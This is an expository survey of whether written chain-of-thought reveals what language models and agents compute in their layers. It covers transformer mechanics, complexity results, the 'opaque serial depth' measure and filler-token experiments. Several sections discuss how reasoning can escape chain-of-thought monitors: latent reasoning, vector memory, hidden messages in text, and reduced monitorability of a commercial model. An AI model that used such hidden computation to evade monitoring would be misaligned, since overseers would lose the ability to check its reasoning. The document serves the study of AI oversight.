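# What Chain-of-Thought Leaves Unseen: Written Reasoning and the Use of Layers in Language Models and Agents

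## The argument, and the two places where a model computes

Chain-of-thought is the intermediate text that a language model writes before it gives an answer or takes an action. Suppose someone asks a model how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. The model can answer immediately, or it can first write that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. Models do better on such problems when they write out the steps. *Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì et al., 2023), a survey that includes the tennis-ball example, reports that PaLM 540B, a large Google model of the time, solved 17 percent of a standard set of school mathematics problems without written steps and 54 percent with them.

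People also read the text to find out what a model is doing, especially when the model works as an agent. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. In each turn, it writes a thought, issues an action and receives an observation, which is the tool's output. The full record of these turns is the agent trajectory, which may be the only evidence available to someone checking the agent's work.

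But the agent computes every token it writes by passing through dozens of layers of arithmetic, and the trajectory does not describe what happens in those layers. This is the basis for the argument that an agent remains a black box even when its reasoning is visible. How far the argument holds depends partly on what "black box" means and partly on empirical facts about the layers.

### How a transformer writes a token

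Most large language models are transformers, networks that read a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predict the next one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the process as follows. The model first looks up an embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers, or vector. The vector then goes up through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which works on each token's vector separately. Neither step replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it:

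vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

This running vector is called the residual stream. Each layer only adds to it, so the vector after the last layer is the sum of the embedding and every layer's output. A layer can still cancel what an earlier layer added by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of models do this.

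At the top, an output matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program that runs the model draws one token from these probabilities and appends it to the text. The new token's embedding then enters at the bottom of the stack, and the process repeats. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

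Computation therefore runs in two directions. Each forward pass goes up through a fixed number of layers, but the model can continue computing across tokens for as long as it keeps writing. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains how the two directions connect. The model caches intermediate results from earlier tokens for attention to read, but each layer can read only what lower layers produced. If the number of balls in the cans first becomes available at layer 30, then at the next token, layers 31 and up can read that result from the cache, but layers 1 to 30 cannot. Those lower layers can use it only if the model writes it down as the token "6".

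An agent's text grows long. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (Cui and Luo, 2026) treats the input at each turn as one cumulative sequence containing all the earlier thoughts, actions and observations. The observations come from outside the model, but the model still processes them through its layers.

### Computation spent and computation used

An observer who knows only the length of the text, and the size of the model, can already estimate how much arithmetic went into it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put the number of operations in a forward pass, per token, at roughly

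2 × parameters + 2 × layers × context length × vector size

Parameters are the model's learned numbers, and their count is multiplied by 2 because each one is used in a multiplication and an addition. The second term is the computation for attention, which grows with the amount of earlier text. The formula doesn't depend on what the token is, so a comma takes as much computation as the answer would in the same position. Some experimental designs let some tokens skip layers, but a standard transformer runs every layer for every token.

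One example is Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that Alibaba released in April 2025. Cui and Luo measured two versions of it. The model card for one version lists 48 layers and 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active for each token. The rest are inactive because the model divides its feed-forward steps among 128 "experts" and uses 8 at a time. Counting only the active parameters, each token requires about 6.6 billion operations. A chain-of-thought of 2,000 tokens requires about 13 trillion operations and 96,000 layer runs, 48 for each token. At the 2,000th token, attention adds about 6 percent to that token's operations, on the simplest version of the formula, in which the attention step is as wide as the residual stream. In a trajectory of tens of thousands of tokens, the attention term becomes as large as the first term. It still depends only on length, so the observer can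 still calculate it.

The amount of computation does not show an observer which of the 48 layers changed the result. Depth use is the extent to which the various layers contribute, as distinct from the number of layers that run. A layer can run in full and make no difference to the next token. Its addition may be tiny, or a later layer may cancel it. When the model wrote "6", that token may already have been the top candidate at layer 20, with the remaining 28 layers only raising its probability, or it may have emerged only at layer 45. The model would do the same amount of computation and print the same text in either case.

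Indirect evidence gives some reason to doubt that the number of layers is a good guide to what depth contributes. Kaplan and colleagues found that a very wide model with 6 layers came within 3 percent of the prediction error of a 48-layer model of similar size. But the two models were trained separately, so the comparison does not show that the 48-layer model left 42 of its layers unused.

### How much a token can carry

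A token can carry far less information than the vector it comes from. The configuration in Hugging Face's *Qwen3MoE* documentation has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and vectors of 2,048 numbers. Choosing one token conveys at most log₂(151,936) bits, or about 17. A vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 32,768 bits, roughly 1,900 times as much. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) makes the same comparison for a vector of 2,560 numbers and gets about 15 bits for the token and 40,960 for the vector.

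Both figures in these ratios are upper limits. Qwen recommends sampling from only the 20 most likely tokens, in which case the draw itself contributes at most 4.3 bits. The vector is stored at 16 bits per number, but a model need not use all of that storage. Elhage and colleagues found that in models with large vectors, the embeddings and the output matrix mostly interact with a small fraction of the available dimensions. They took the rest to be free space that layers can use to pass information to one another, and they expected heavy demand for it because the layers contain far more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions. So the vector probably carries much more information than the token, but the storage figures don't show how much more.

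Wang and colleagues have evidence that some of the difference matters. A standard model discards its top-layer vector once the program has drawn a token. They trained models with 1 billion parameters to take that vector as input to the bottom layer, along with the token. Using the same weights, the models did better on mathematics and coding problems with the vector than without it, and their written reasoning was often shorter. The vector evidently held useful information that the token left out. However, the weights had been trained with this feedback, which may exaggerate its benefit, and the gain in accuracy does not measure how many bits the token left out.

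### The black-box argument

Cui and Luo supply the argument's starting point in a sentence about earlier work on agents. Techniques such as chain-of-thought put intermediate reasoning into the text, and reliance on this, they write, "largely treats the model as a black box" and overlooks how the model allocates its internal resources. Spelled out, the argument goes something like this:

1. Someone who watches an agent sees its trajectory, which is text.
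2. Each token the agent writes comes from a forward pass through all the layers.
3. The text does not report which layers changed the result.
4. What the text does not report about the layers, a reader cannot infer from it.
5. So nobody who has only the text can know how the agent uses its layers, and in this respect the agent is a black box.

For a standard transformer, the first three premises are hard to dispute. The conclusion also requires the fourth, which does not appear in the sentence where Cui and Luo complain about what other researchers have neglected.

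Their two citations do not supply it either. In one, a survey, Mialon and colleagues remark that people often consider deep learning models to be black boxes, then say that intermediate steps and tools should make models *easier* to interpret. They also warn that a model can reach the correct answer through steps that make no sense, which is a reason to doubt the steps but has nothing to do with layers.

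The other is Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*. They gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 documents, exactly one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was generally highest when that document came at the beginning or the end. With 20 or 30 documents and the answer in the worst position, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than the 56.1 percent it scored with no documents. Liu and colleagues treated the models as black boxes, measuring their accuracy and reaching the closed ones through their makers' programming interfaces. They still learned something about how models use one resource, their context, which weakens the claim that outsiders can learn nothing about how models use another.

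### Access and understanding

A "black box" can be a system whose internals we can't access, or one whose internals we can access but don't understand. Someone who rents a closed model through an interface sees only the text that goes in and comes out. Someone who runs Qwen3 on their own machine can use Hugging Face's software to get the vector after every layer, the attention weights, and the scores used to choose experts. But for a chain-of-thought of 2,000 tokens, the layer vectors alone contain about 200 million numbers, and printing them doesn't explain what they mean. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding a transformer to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Their first attempt, in 2021, dealt with toy models that had at most two layers and no feed-forward steps.

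Cui and Luo work with open models, so they have access to the models' internals but lack an understanding of them. Most people who use a commercial agent lack access as well, so the argument is stronger for them.

The fourth premise is false for anyone who has the weights. The weights and the tokens together determine every vector in the network, apart from rounding errors. Someone with both can feed a finished trajectory back through the model and recompute what each layer added, though interpreting the result is a separate problem.

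Whether the premise is true for someone who has only the text is an empirical question. A runner's split times do not record heart rate, but a coach who has seen enough runners with heart monitors can guess heart rate fairly well from the splits. Layer use might be predictable from text in the same way. Late layers might matter more for the number after an equals sign than for the word "the", or more in the tenth turn of a task than in the first. Cui and Luo themselves report that agents draw on more and deeper layers in later turns. If that holds up, the turn number is a clue to layer use that anyone can see in the trajectory. Researchers can also check such guesses. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) tracks how a model's prediction for each token settles from layer to layer, which gives a measure of depth to compare with the text.

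The guesses may turn out to be poor. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) studies a related problem, how to identify the steps in a chain-of-thought that matter most to the final answer. It found that activations, the numbers inside the network, hold more information about this than the tokens do. The finding is about steps rather than layers, so it bears on the fourth premise only by analogy, but in this case someone who reads only the text is at a measurable disadvantage.

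### Real reasons and where the work was done

Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning matches the process that produced the answer. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models reason over several steps, lists it among the critical questions that remain about chain-of-thought. Whether the text is faithful is a separate question from whether it shows where in the network the work was done, and answering one does not necessarily answer the other.

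If a model writes that it multiplied 2 by 3 and then added 5, and it did, its text is faithful, but a reader still can't tell whether the sum was computed at layer 15 or layer 45. Similarly, a researcher could establish that the last ten layers settled the answer without learning whether the model added the numbers or took a shortcut, such as a direct association between the question and a familiar answer. Pan and colleagues describe several studies that found models taking such shortcuts on questions that seem to require a chain of steps. An experiment showing that a model misstated its reasons therefore doesn't directly support the argument about layers, though it does give people a reason to examine the layers.

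The two questions are still connected, because a model with a fixed number of layers can carry out only so many steps in a row within a single forward pass. A long enough sequence of dependent steps therefore has to go through the written text. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) start from this consequence in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* and try to calculate how long the sequence has to be.

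## What theory says about reasoning that stays hidden

Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and gives a language model a list of swaps, such as cup 2 with cup 5, then cup 1 with cup 2. Each swap acts on the result of the previous one. If a 48-layer model handled the swaps in order, one per layer, it would run out of layers after 48 swaps.

A quicker method is possible because a layer works on every position in the text at the same time. The model could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on. It would need 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers stays fixed. Nobody has found a method that avoids this growth.

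Writing avoids the problem because every layer can use a result that the model has written down. If the model writes the ball's position after every swap, then for each token it only has to find the last position, find the next swap and apply it.

In 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues used this to argue for monitoring chain-of-thought. Brown-Cohen and colleagues quote their claim that "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks", which means that on a hard enough task, some of the reasoning has to appear where people can read it. The argument doesn't cover tasks whose steps all fit in one forward pass, so its strength depends on how many steps can fit.

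### Transformers with and without written steps

Complexity theorists study such limits with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple operations, called gates, wired from the inputs to an output. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Depth measures how many operations have to happen one after another, however many can happen side by side. Theorists sort problems into classes according to the circuits or programs that can solve them:

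| Class | What can solve its problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Circuits of fixed depth with "and", "or" and "not" gates | Is any of the inputs a 1? |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus gates that output 1 when most of their inputs are 1 | Are most of the inputs 1? |
| NC¹ | Circuits with at most two inputs per gate, whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length | Where is the ball after these swaps? |
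| L | Programs whose working memory grows only with the logarithm of the input length | Where does a trail end, if each stop names the next? |
| NL | The same programs, if they may also guess | Can a driver get from A to B on one-way streets? |
| P | Programs whose running time grows polynomially, as n² or n³ does and 2ⁿ does not | What follows from a set of if-then rules? |
| P/poly | Circuits of polynomial size, with a separate design allowed for each input length | Every problem in P, and some others |

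The circuits in the first three rows also have polynomial size. Each class contains the ones above it. TC⁰ is larger than AC⁰, because no AC⁰ circuit can decide whether most of its inputs are 1. Nobody has proved that any class after TC⁰, up to P, is larger than the one before it.

A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the usual proof. The proof replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit and joins these circuits together. Because the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the combined circuit is also fixed. Attention averages over all the tokens, which requires the majority gates of TC⁰. The theorem assumes that the model's numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. If the precision is fixed, the limit drops to AC⁰.

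Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the limit changes when the model writes t tokens before answering an input of length n. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they proved that

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

TIME(t) is the set of problems a program can solve in t steps, and CoT(t) is the set some transformer can solve by writing t tokens. A transformer can carry out any program by writing about one token per step, and a program can reproduce what a transformer does with t tokens in roughly t² steps.

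The proof of the first half uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer whose head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token records one step of the machine. To identify the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up all earlier movements to get the head's position, finds the most recent token written when the head was there, and reads the symbol recorded in that token. Attention can do this in a fixed number of layers.

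The problems a transformer can solve depend heavily on how many tokens it writes before answering. If that number grows with the logarithm of the input length, Merrill and Sabharwal show that the transformer can solve only problems in L, and they knew of no problem on which so few tokens would help. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a tighter bound, TC⁰, which would make so few tokens no better than answering immediately. If the number grows in proportion to the input length, the transformer can solve the cup problem and any other that involves tracking a fixed number of possible states. With a polynomial number of tokens, it can solve exactly the problems in P.

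*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for circuits. A transformer of fixed depth and fixed precision that writes T tokens can simulate any circuit of T gates, for any polynomial T. In effect, it writes one token for each gate in order, so it can simulate the circuit however deep it is.

These theorems establish what written steps make possible. The claim that a transformer *cannot* do the same without them mostly rests on unproved assumptions:

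- For the cup problem, the assumption is that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹.
- For the one-way streets, it is that TC⁰ is smaller than NL, or that L is smaller than NL if the model may write a logarithmic number of tokens.
- For the hardest problems in P, it is that TC⁰, or L in the logarithmic case, is smaller than P.
- For Li and colleagues' comparison at logarithmic precision, it is that TC⁰ is smaller than P/poly.

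Only the comparison at fixed precision avoids such assumptions, because a fixed-precision transformer without written steps is confined to AC⁰, whose limits have been proved.

These results all concern the best weights that could exist, which training may never find. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered normalisation step, so even the positive results don't apply directly to a commercial model.

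### Whether 2026 changed the assumptions

AI systems settled several famous problems in 2026, but these assumptions were apparently still unproven in August. Kolaitis and Sengupta then still listed whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question, and a proof that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹ or NL would have answered it, since P contains both.

In October, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a different assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Under the hypothesis, any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(εn) steps, for some fixed ε above zero. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time of the new algorithms as 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)), where the exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. *Simulating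 Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) extends the speed-up from 3-SAT to every program that is allowed to guess.

The refutation does not affect the assumptions about transformers. Those assumptions concern problems that small circuits or fast programs can solve, and how those problems compare with one another. The new algorithms solve a harder problem slightly faster, but they still take far more than polynomial time.

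Ryan Williams showed earlier that algorithms faster than exhaustive search can lead to proofs that certain circuits are too weak to solve certain problems. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026) uses the new algorithms for this purpose. Such work could eventually help prove separations like the ones the transformer theorems assume.

The refutation does affect estimates of how much a model would have to write. By Merrill and Sabharwal's upper bound, a transformer that solved 3-SAT quickly would yield a fast ordinary program, so the old hypothesis implied that the number of tokens had to grow exponentially with n. Now it can grow slightly more slowly, but this makes no practical difference. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that the algorithms it studied bring no gain on general 3-SAT problems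 with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The theorems about transformers have the same weakness, because they also describe behavior as inputs grow without limit. If each of 48 layers could do one round of combining swaps, a model could follow 2^48 swaps, or about 280 trillion, without writing anything. No context window holds a list that long. So even if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a 48-layer model might be able to solve every cup problem it is actually given without writing. To find out, researchers need to know how many swaps a particular model can follow without writing.

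### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose such a number. They treat a neural network as a circuit whose wires carry ordinary numbers. A gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger, or apply a function such as a square root to one number. Each gate adds 1 to the depth. The network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. This definition avoids arguments about what counts as a layer. The circuit's size must be polynomial in the number of parameters, because otherwise a giant lookup table with an answer for every possible input would make any network look shallow.

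To define opaque serial depth for a model that writes text, they join all the forward passes into one large circuit, in which each new token feeds into the later passes. They mark the points whose contents people can understand, called interpretable nodes. In an ordinary language model, these are the prompt tokens and the tokens the model writes. The opaque serial depth is the depth of the deepest function that computes an interpretable node from the interpretable nodes before it.

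Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably intractable, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the network's own operations form such a circuit. The search algorithm therefore works backwards through these operations from a marked node and stops when it reaches another marked node. At each operation, it adds the operation's depth to the depth of its deepest input. A sum of n numbers has depth log₂ n, rounded up, because gates can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, until one number remains.

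Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron ends with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Leaving out biases, the count goes like this:

1. In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (depth 1) and applies the ReLU (1), for a total of 2.
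2. In the second hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the four incoming numbers by weights, all at the same time (1), adds the four products (2) and applies the ReLU (1), for a total of 4.
3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds the products (2), for a total of 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Widening the hidden layers from four neurons to eight would raise it only to 11, since each of the two sums would need one more round. Adding another hidden layer of four neurons instead would raise it to 13. Depth therefore depends much more on the number of layers than on their width.

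The same method works for real models. Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, has 48 layers. Counting by hand, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give each layer a depth of

45 + 7 log₂(vector size) + 2 log₂(attention head size) + log₂(feed-forward width) + 2 log₂(tokens in view)

The vectors have 3,840 numbers, the attention heads 256 and the feed-forward steps 15,360. Rounded up, the logarithms are 12, 8 and 14, so the first four terms come to 45 + 84 + 16 + 14 = 159. In 40 of the layers, attention covers only the most recent 1,024 tokens, which adds 2 × 10 and makes 179. In the other eight, it covers the whole context of T tokens. Looking up the embedding adds 19, a final normalisation 18 and the output matrix 13. The total is

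40 × 179 + 8 × (159 + 2 log₂ T) + 50 = 8,482 + 16 log₂ T

At the full context of 128,000 tokens, log₂ T rounds up to 17, which gives 8,754. Doubling the context would add just 16.

In a layer of depth 179, normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard size, accounts for 86, so the total of 8,754 is not a count of reasoning steps. The total also depends on what a gate is allowed to compute. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit values. They also run normalisation alongside other operations where possible. For the smaller Gemma 3 1B, they get a depth of 1,954, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 4,490 by hand and 5,728 with their automatic calculator. Because all three are valid upper bounds for the same model, Sheffield and colleagues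 recommend that developers who keep their designs secret report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculated in the same way.

### Designs that let hidden computation grow

Comparisons between designs are more robust than single figures. In the bounds below, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the vector size and K the number of steps between readable states. O(...) means "at most this, up to a constant factor".

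| Design | Bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes readable tokens | O(L (log T + log D)) |
| Recurrent network | O((L + T) log D) |
| Continuous latent reasoning, K steps | O(K L (log T + log D)) |
| Text diffusion, if each step's output is readable | The depth of a single step |
| Model with black-box memory | No bound in terms of L, T and D |

In a transformer, a hidden chain of operations can go up through the layers, but it ends when the model writes a token. A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so the chain can also run along the text, and its maximum length grows in proportion to the text's length. This is only an upper bound, and some recurrent designs can do the same computation in fewer sequential steps. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Mamba, which people usually run as a recurrent network, can compute each token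 with only logarithmically more depth than a transformer.

In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its last vector back in as the next input without choosing a token. Each step adds a whole forward pass to the hidden chain. If Gemma 3 12B took 1,000 latent steps, the bound would rise from 8,754 to about 8.75 million (1,000 × 8,754). The exact figure is slightly lower because latent steps skip the token lookup and the output matrix. If the model wrote 1,000 ordinary tokens instead, the bound would remain 8,754.

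Sheffield and colleagues estimate that the depth of standard models would grow about 22% a year if recent trends in computing power continued. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take about 34 years. They found no open model with written reasoning whose depth exceeds 17,000.

Written text doesn't rule out a long hidden chain of reasoning. Wang and colleagues' models feed the top-layer vector back to the bottom but still write ordinary tokens, so the hidden chain could run through the entire response without a reader noticing anything unusual.

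Looped transformers are an intermediate case. They run the same layers several times before producing each token, so k loops multiply the depth by about k. They could also do without written reasoning for many purposes. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a looped transformer can carry out any deterministic computation that chain-of-thought can, using one loop for each token the chain-of-thought model writes.

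Such changes may already have reached commercial models. The chain-of-thought of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially less useful for monitoring than those of its predecessors. Sheffield and colleagues consider greater depth a plausible contributor, though they say the cause is unclear. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would rule out a thousandfold increase but allow a doubling.

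For agents, memory is the most important entry in the table. If an agent keeps its notes as text, or exchanges text with other agents, its opaque serial depth stays that of a single forward pass, however long it works. If it stores vectors instead, each round of reading, computing and storing adds to that depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues can then bound the depth only by counting something such as the number of times the agent writes to memory.

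### The mixture-of-experts comparison

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest that mixture-of-experts models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which use only a few of their experts for each token, probably have lower depth than ordinary dense models. They base this on one comparison, in which their calculator gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11.4 billion active parameters and 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B.

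The two models differ in much more than their experts. The first has 28 layers, vectors of 2,048 numbers and a context of 512 tokens. Gemma 3 12B has 48 layers and vectors of 3,840 numbers, and the calculation used its full context of 128,000 tokens. The Gemma formula gives about 4,700 for a dense model with the first model's dimensions. The calculator overestimates hand counts by about 28 percent, so it would give roughly 6,000. The dimensions alone therefore account for almost three quarters of the difference. Gemma 3 also has extra normalisation steps. If the first model lacks them, as the description "vanilla" suggests, the estimate of 4,700 falls to about 4,400, and the experts account for little of the difference.

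A later comparison, in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), gives the opposite result, with a depth of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B A4B and 13,750 for the dense Gemma 4 31B. This comparison is also misleading, because the program that runs the first model sorts tokens by expert and later restores their order, purely for efficiency, and the calculator counts the sorting as depth. Without the sorting, both designs have the same asymptotic bound. Experts can let developers add parameters without adding layers, which would keep depth down, but a mixture-of-experts model doesn't necessarily have fewer layers than a dense one. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses experts, has as many layers as the dense Gemma 3 12B.

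### What counts as interpretable

Opaque serial depth depends heavily on which nodes count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that "interpretable" has no clean, formal definition. They suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what a node contains, or considering how the node was trained. A node that learned to imitate human text probably uses words as people do, but training that rewards only correct answers makes this less likely. They think current chains of thought are probably still interpretable, but that much more training that rewards only correct answers could change this.

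DiffusionGemma's calculated depth depends heavily on what counts as interpretable. The model drafts a block of text all at once and revises it in up to 48 steps, passing both tokens and vectors from one step to the next. Engels and colleagues calculate a depth of 608,016 if the vectors are uninterpretable and 23,571 if they are interpretable. The model usually takes 12 to 16 steps, which would reduce the larger figure to about a third. Engels and colleagues favour the smaller figure because the model did equally well on their benchmarks when they cut the vectors down to a few likely tokens. Sheffield and colleagues still classify the model as having high depth.

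The two groups who developed the measure also disagree about a method that feeds the model a weighted blend of likely tokens instead of a single token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count the blends as interpretable, since they consist of ordinary tokens and the training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model never saw such blends in its original training. Over 1,000 steps, the depths the two groups would assign to the same model differ by a factor of 1,000.

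Sheffield and colleagues designed their rule so that a developer can apply it before training. A node counts as interpretable if it started out producing human-readable material, if its outputs have not expanded beyond that, and if nobody has altered the model to treat them as another kind of data. As a result, a chain-of-thought still counts as interpretable after it has drifted into gibberish. Hidden codes are a problem for any rule that relies on the text, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite proofs that transformers can in principle write text containing hidden messages that no observer could detect.

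Even a node that people understand is only a snapshot. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model whose draft reads "The answer is 8" at one step and "The answer is 7" at the next. The drafts show that the model changed its answer, but not why.

### A ceiling on serial work

Someone who knows the design of a standard transformer and has its text therefore knows that its layers could perform only a limited number of operations in a row between one token and the next. This qualifies the black-box argument but does not refute it, because neither this limit nor the number of layers shows how much of the available computation a trained model uses. Experiments are needed to determine how many steps trained models can carry out without text.

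Depth can also include operations that contribute nothing to reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues trace 12,200 units of depth in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, to a routine that repeatedly rescales tables of 16 numbers and has no learned parameters. They regard this as a flaw in their definition of depth.

The ceiling also does not limit parallel work. In a single forward pass, a model can compare thousands of passages or weigh many options side by side, as long as no single line of computation is too long. Sheffield and colleagues propose a separate measure of parallel work, the total number of operations a system can carry out without going through readable text. By that measure, a group of agents that exchange vectors can do far more hidden work than one such agent running for the same time.

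A model can also move reasoning out of its text without changing its opaque serial depth, the ceiling on hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues discuss a training method that teaches a model to do several steps of its chain-of-thought inside one forward pass, so that it writes less and does more of the work in its layers.

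## Experiments that change or remove the written reasoning

The simplest way to find out how much a model can do without written reasoning is to make it answer immediately. Greenblatt (2025, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*) did this with 907 mostly easy competition problems, largely from American middle-school and Hungarian high-school contests. The prompt contained ten example problems followed only by their answers. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also started the reply with "Answer:", which left no room for written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45 percent of the problems this way and 90.6 percent with 12,000 tokens for written reasoning.

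The written reasoning helps here, since the model loses half its correct answers without it. But the model solved about 400 problems with no visible steps, and memorization probably doesn't explain that. On better-known contest problems, it scored 80 to 90 percent without written reasoning and did as well on hard ones as on easy ones, which suggests it had seen them before. Greenblatt left those problems out. On the 907 that remained, accuracy fell smoothly as difficulty rose.

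A newer model scored far higher on pure calculation. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, with its reasoning turned off, still got 98.5 percent of four-digit multiplications right and 99.8 percent of arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. GPT-5.2 got 33 and 23 percent. The interface for these two models doesn't let outsiders write the start of the reply, so the researchers had to trust the setting that turns reasoning off. Because the models are closed, outsiders can't be certain that they wrote no reasoning before answering.

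### Filler tokens

A model that answers immediately can compute only at the positions of the prompt. Researchers can give it more positions by putting filler tokens, a meaningless sequence such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. The model runs all its layers at every dot and can draw on the question there. This extra computation runs in parallel, so it doesn't lengthen the chain of sequential operations.

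Early tests found no benefit from filler tokens. Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, tried strings such as "a b c d e" with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, and none of the models improved. Lanham and colleagues (2023) replaced written reasoning with periods and also found no improvement.

Two other groups trained models to use filler tokens. Goyal and colleagues (2023) introduced a special pause token. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), models that had pause tokens from pretraining onwards improved on a range of benchmarks, while adding the tokens only in fine-tuning gave mixed results. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that small transformers can learn to use dots on tasks that split into parallel parts, but only with training examples designed for the purpose. It also noted that the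 failures of commercial models might just reflect the models' size.

Greenblatt's tests showed that many newer models benefit without such training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in several experiments, all without written reasoning.

| Model | Task | No filler | Filler | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Arithmetic, 5 to 7 operations | 10.5 | 10.3 | Greenblatt |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Arithmetic, 5 to 7 operations | 46.8 | 58.7 | Greenblatt |
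| Claude Opus 4.5 | Competition problems | 45.2 | 51.0 | Greenblatt |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Four-digit multiplication | 71.8 | 81.8 | Baherwani and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Four-digit multiplication | 70.6 | 77.9 | Baherwani and colleagues |
| GLM-5 | Four-digit multiplication | 42.2 | 39.2 | Baherwani and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3 | A recalled fact plus a number | 54 | 72 | Brauer and colleagues |
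| DeepSeek V3 | System of equations | 31.1 | 61.0 | Brauer and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | System of equations | 18.4 | 36.4 | Brauer and colleagues |

A typical recalled-fact problem is to add 93 to Mozart's age at death. In the systems of equations, each value depends on the one before it, as in finding 3y − 79 when x = 51 and y = 2x − 21.

At least for Opus 4.5, the improvement came from the filler tokens themselves, not from the prompt's announcement that filler would give "extra space to process the problem". When Greenblatt kept the announcement but left out the filler, the model stayed at 45.8 percent. When he included the filler but described it as a distraction, the model reached 51.1 percent. Dots and lorem ipsum worked about as well as counting.

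Repeating the problem several times helped about as much as filler, and it was more reliable with weaker models. Ten copies raised Opus 4.5's arithmetic accuracy from 46.8 to 59.8 percent. With five copies of a competition problem, it correctly counted the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (7 × 5 × 3 = 105). Repetition may help because the model can attend only to earlier text. In the second copy, it can process the start of the problem with access to the end.

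The benefit varies widely. Filler cut Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score from 53.2 to 31.8 percent, while repetition raised it to 68.3. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B and found that the kinds that hurt multiplication most with no examples in the prompt helped most with ten. Lists of animals or fruits cut another Qwen model's multiplication accuracy to nearly zero because the model wrote at length instead of answering briefly.

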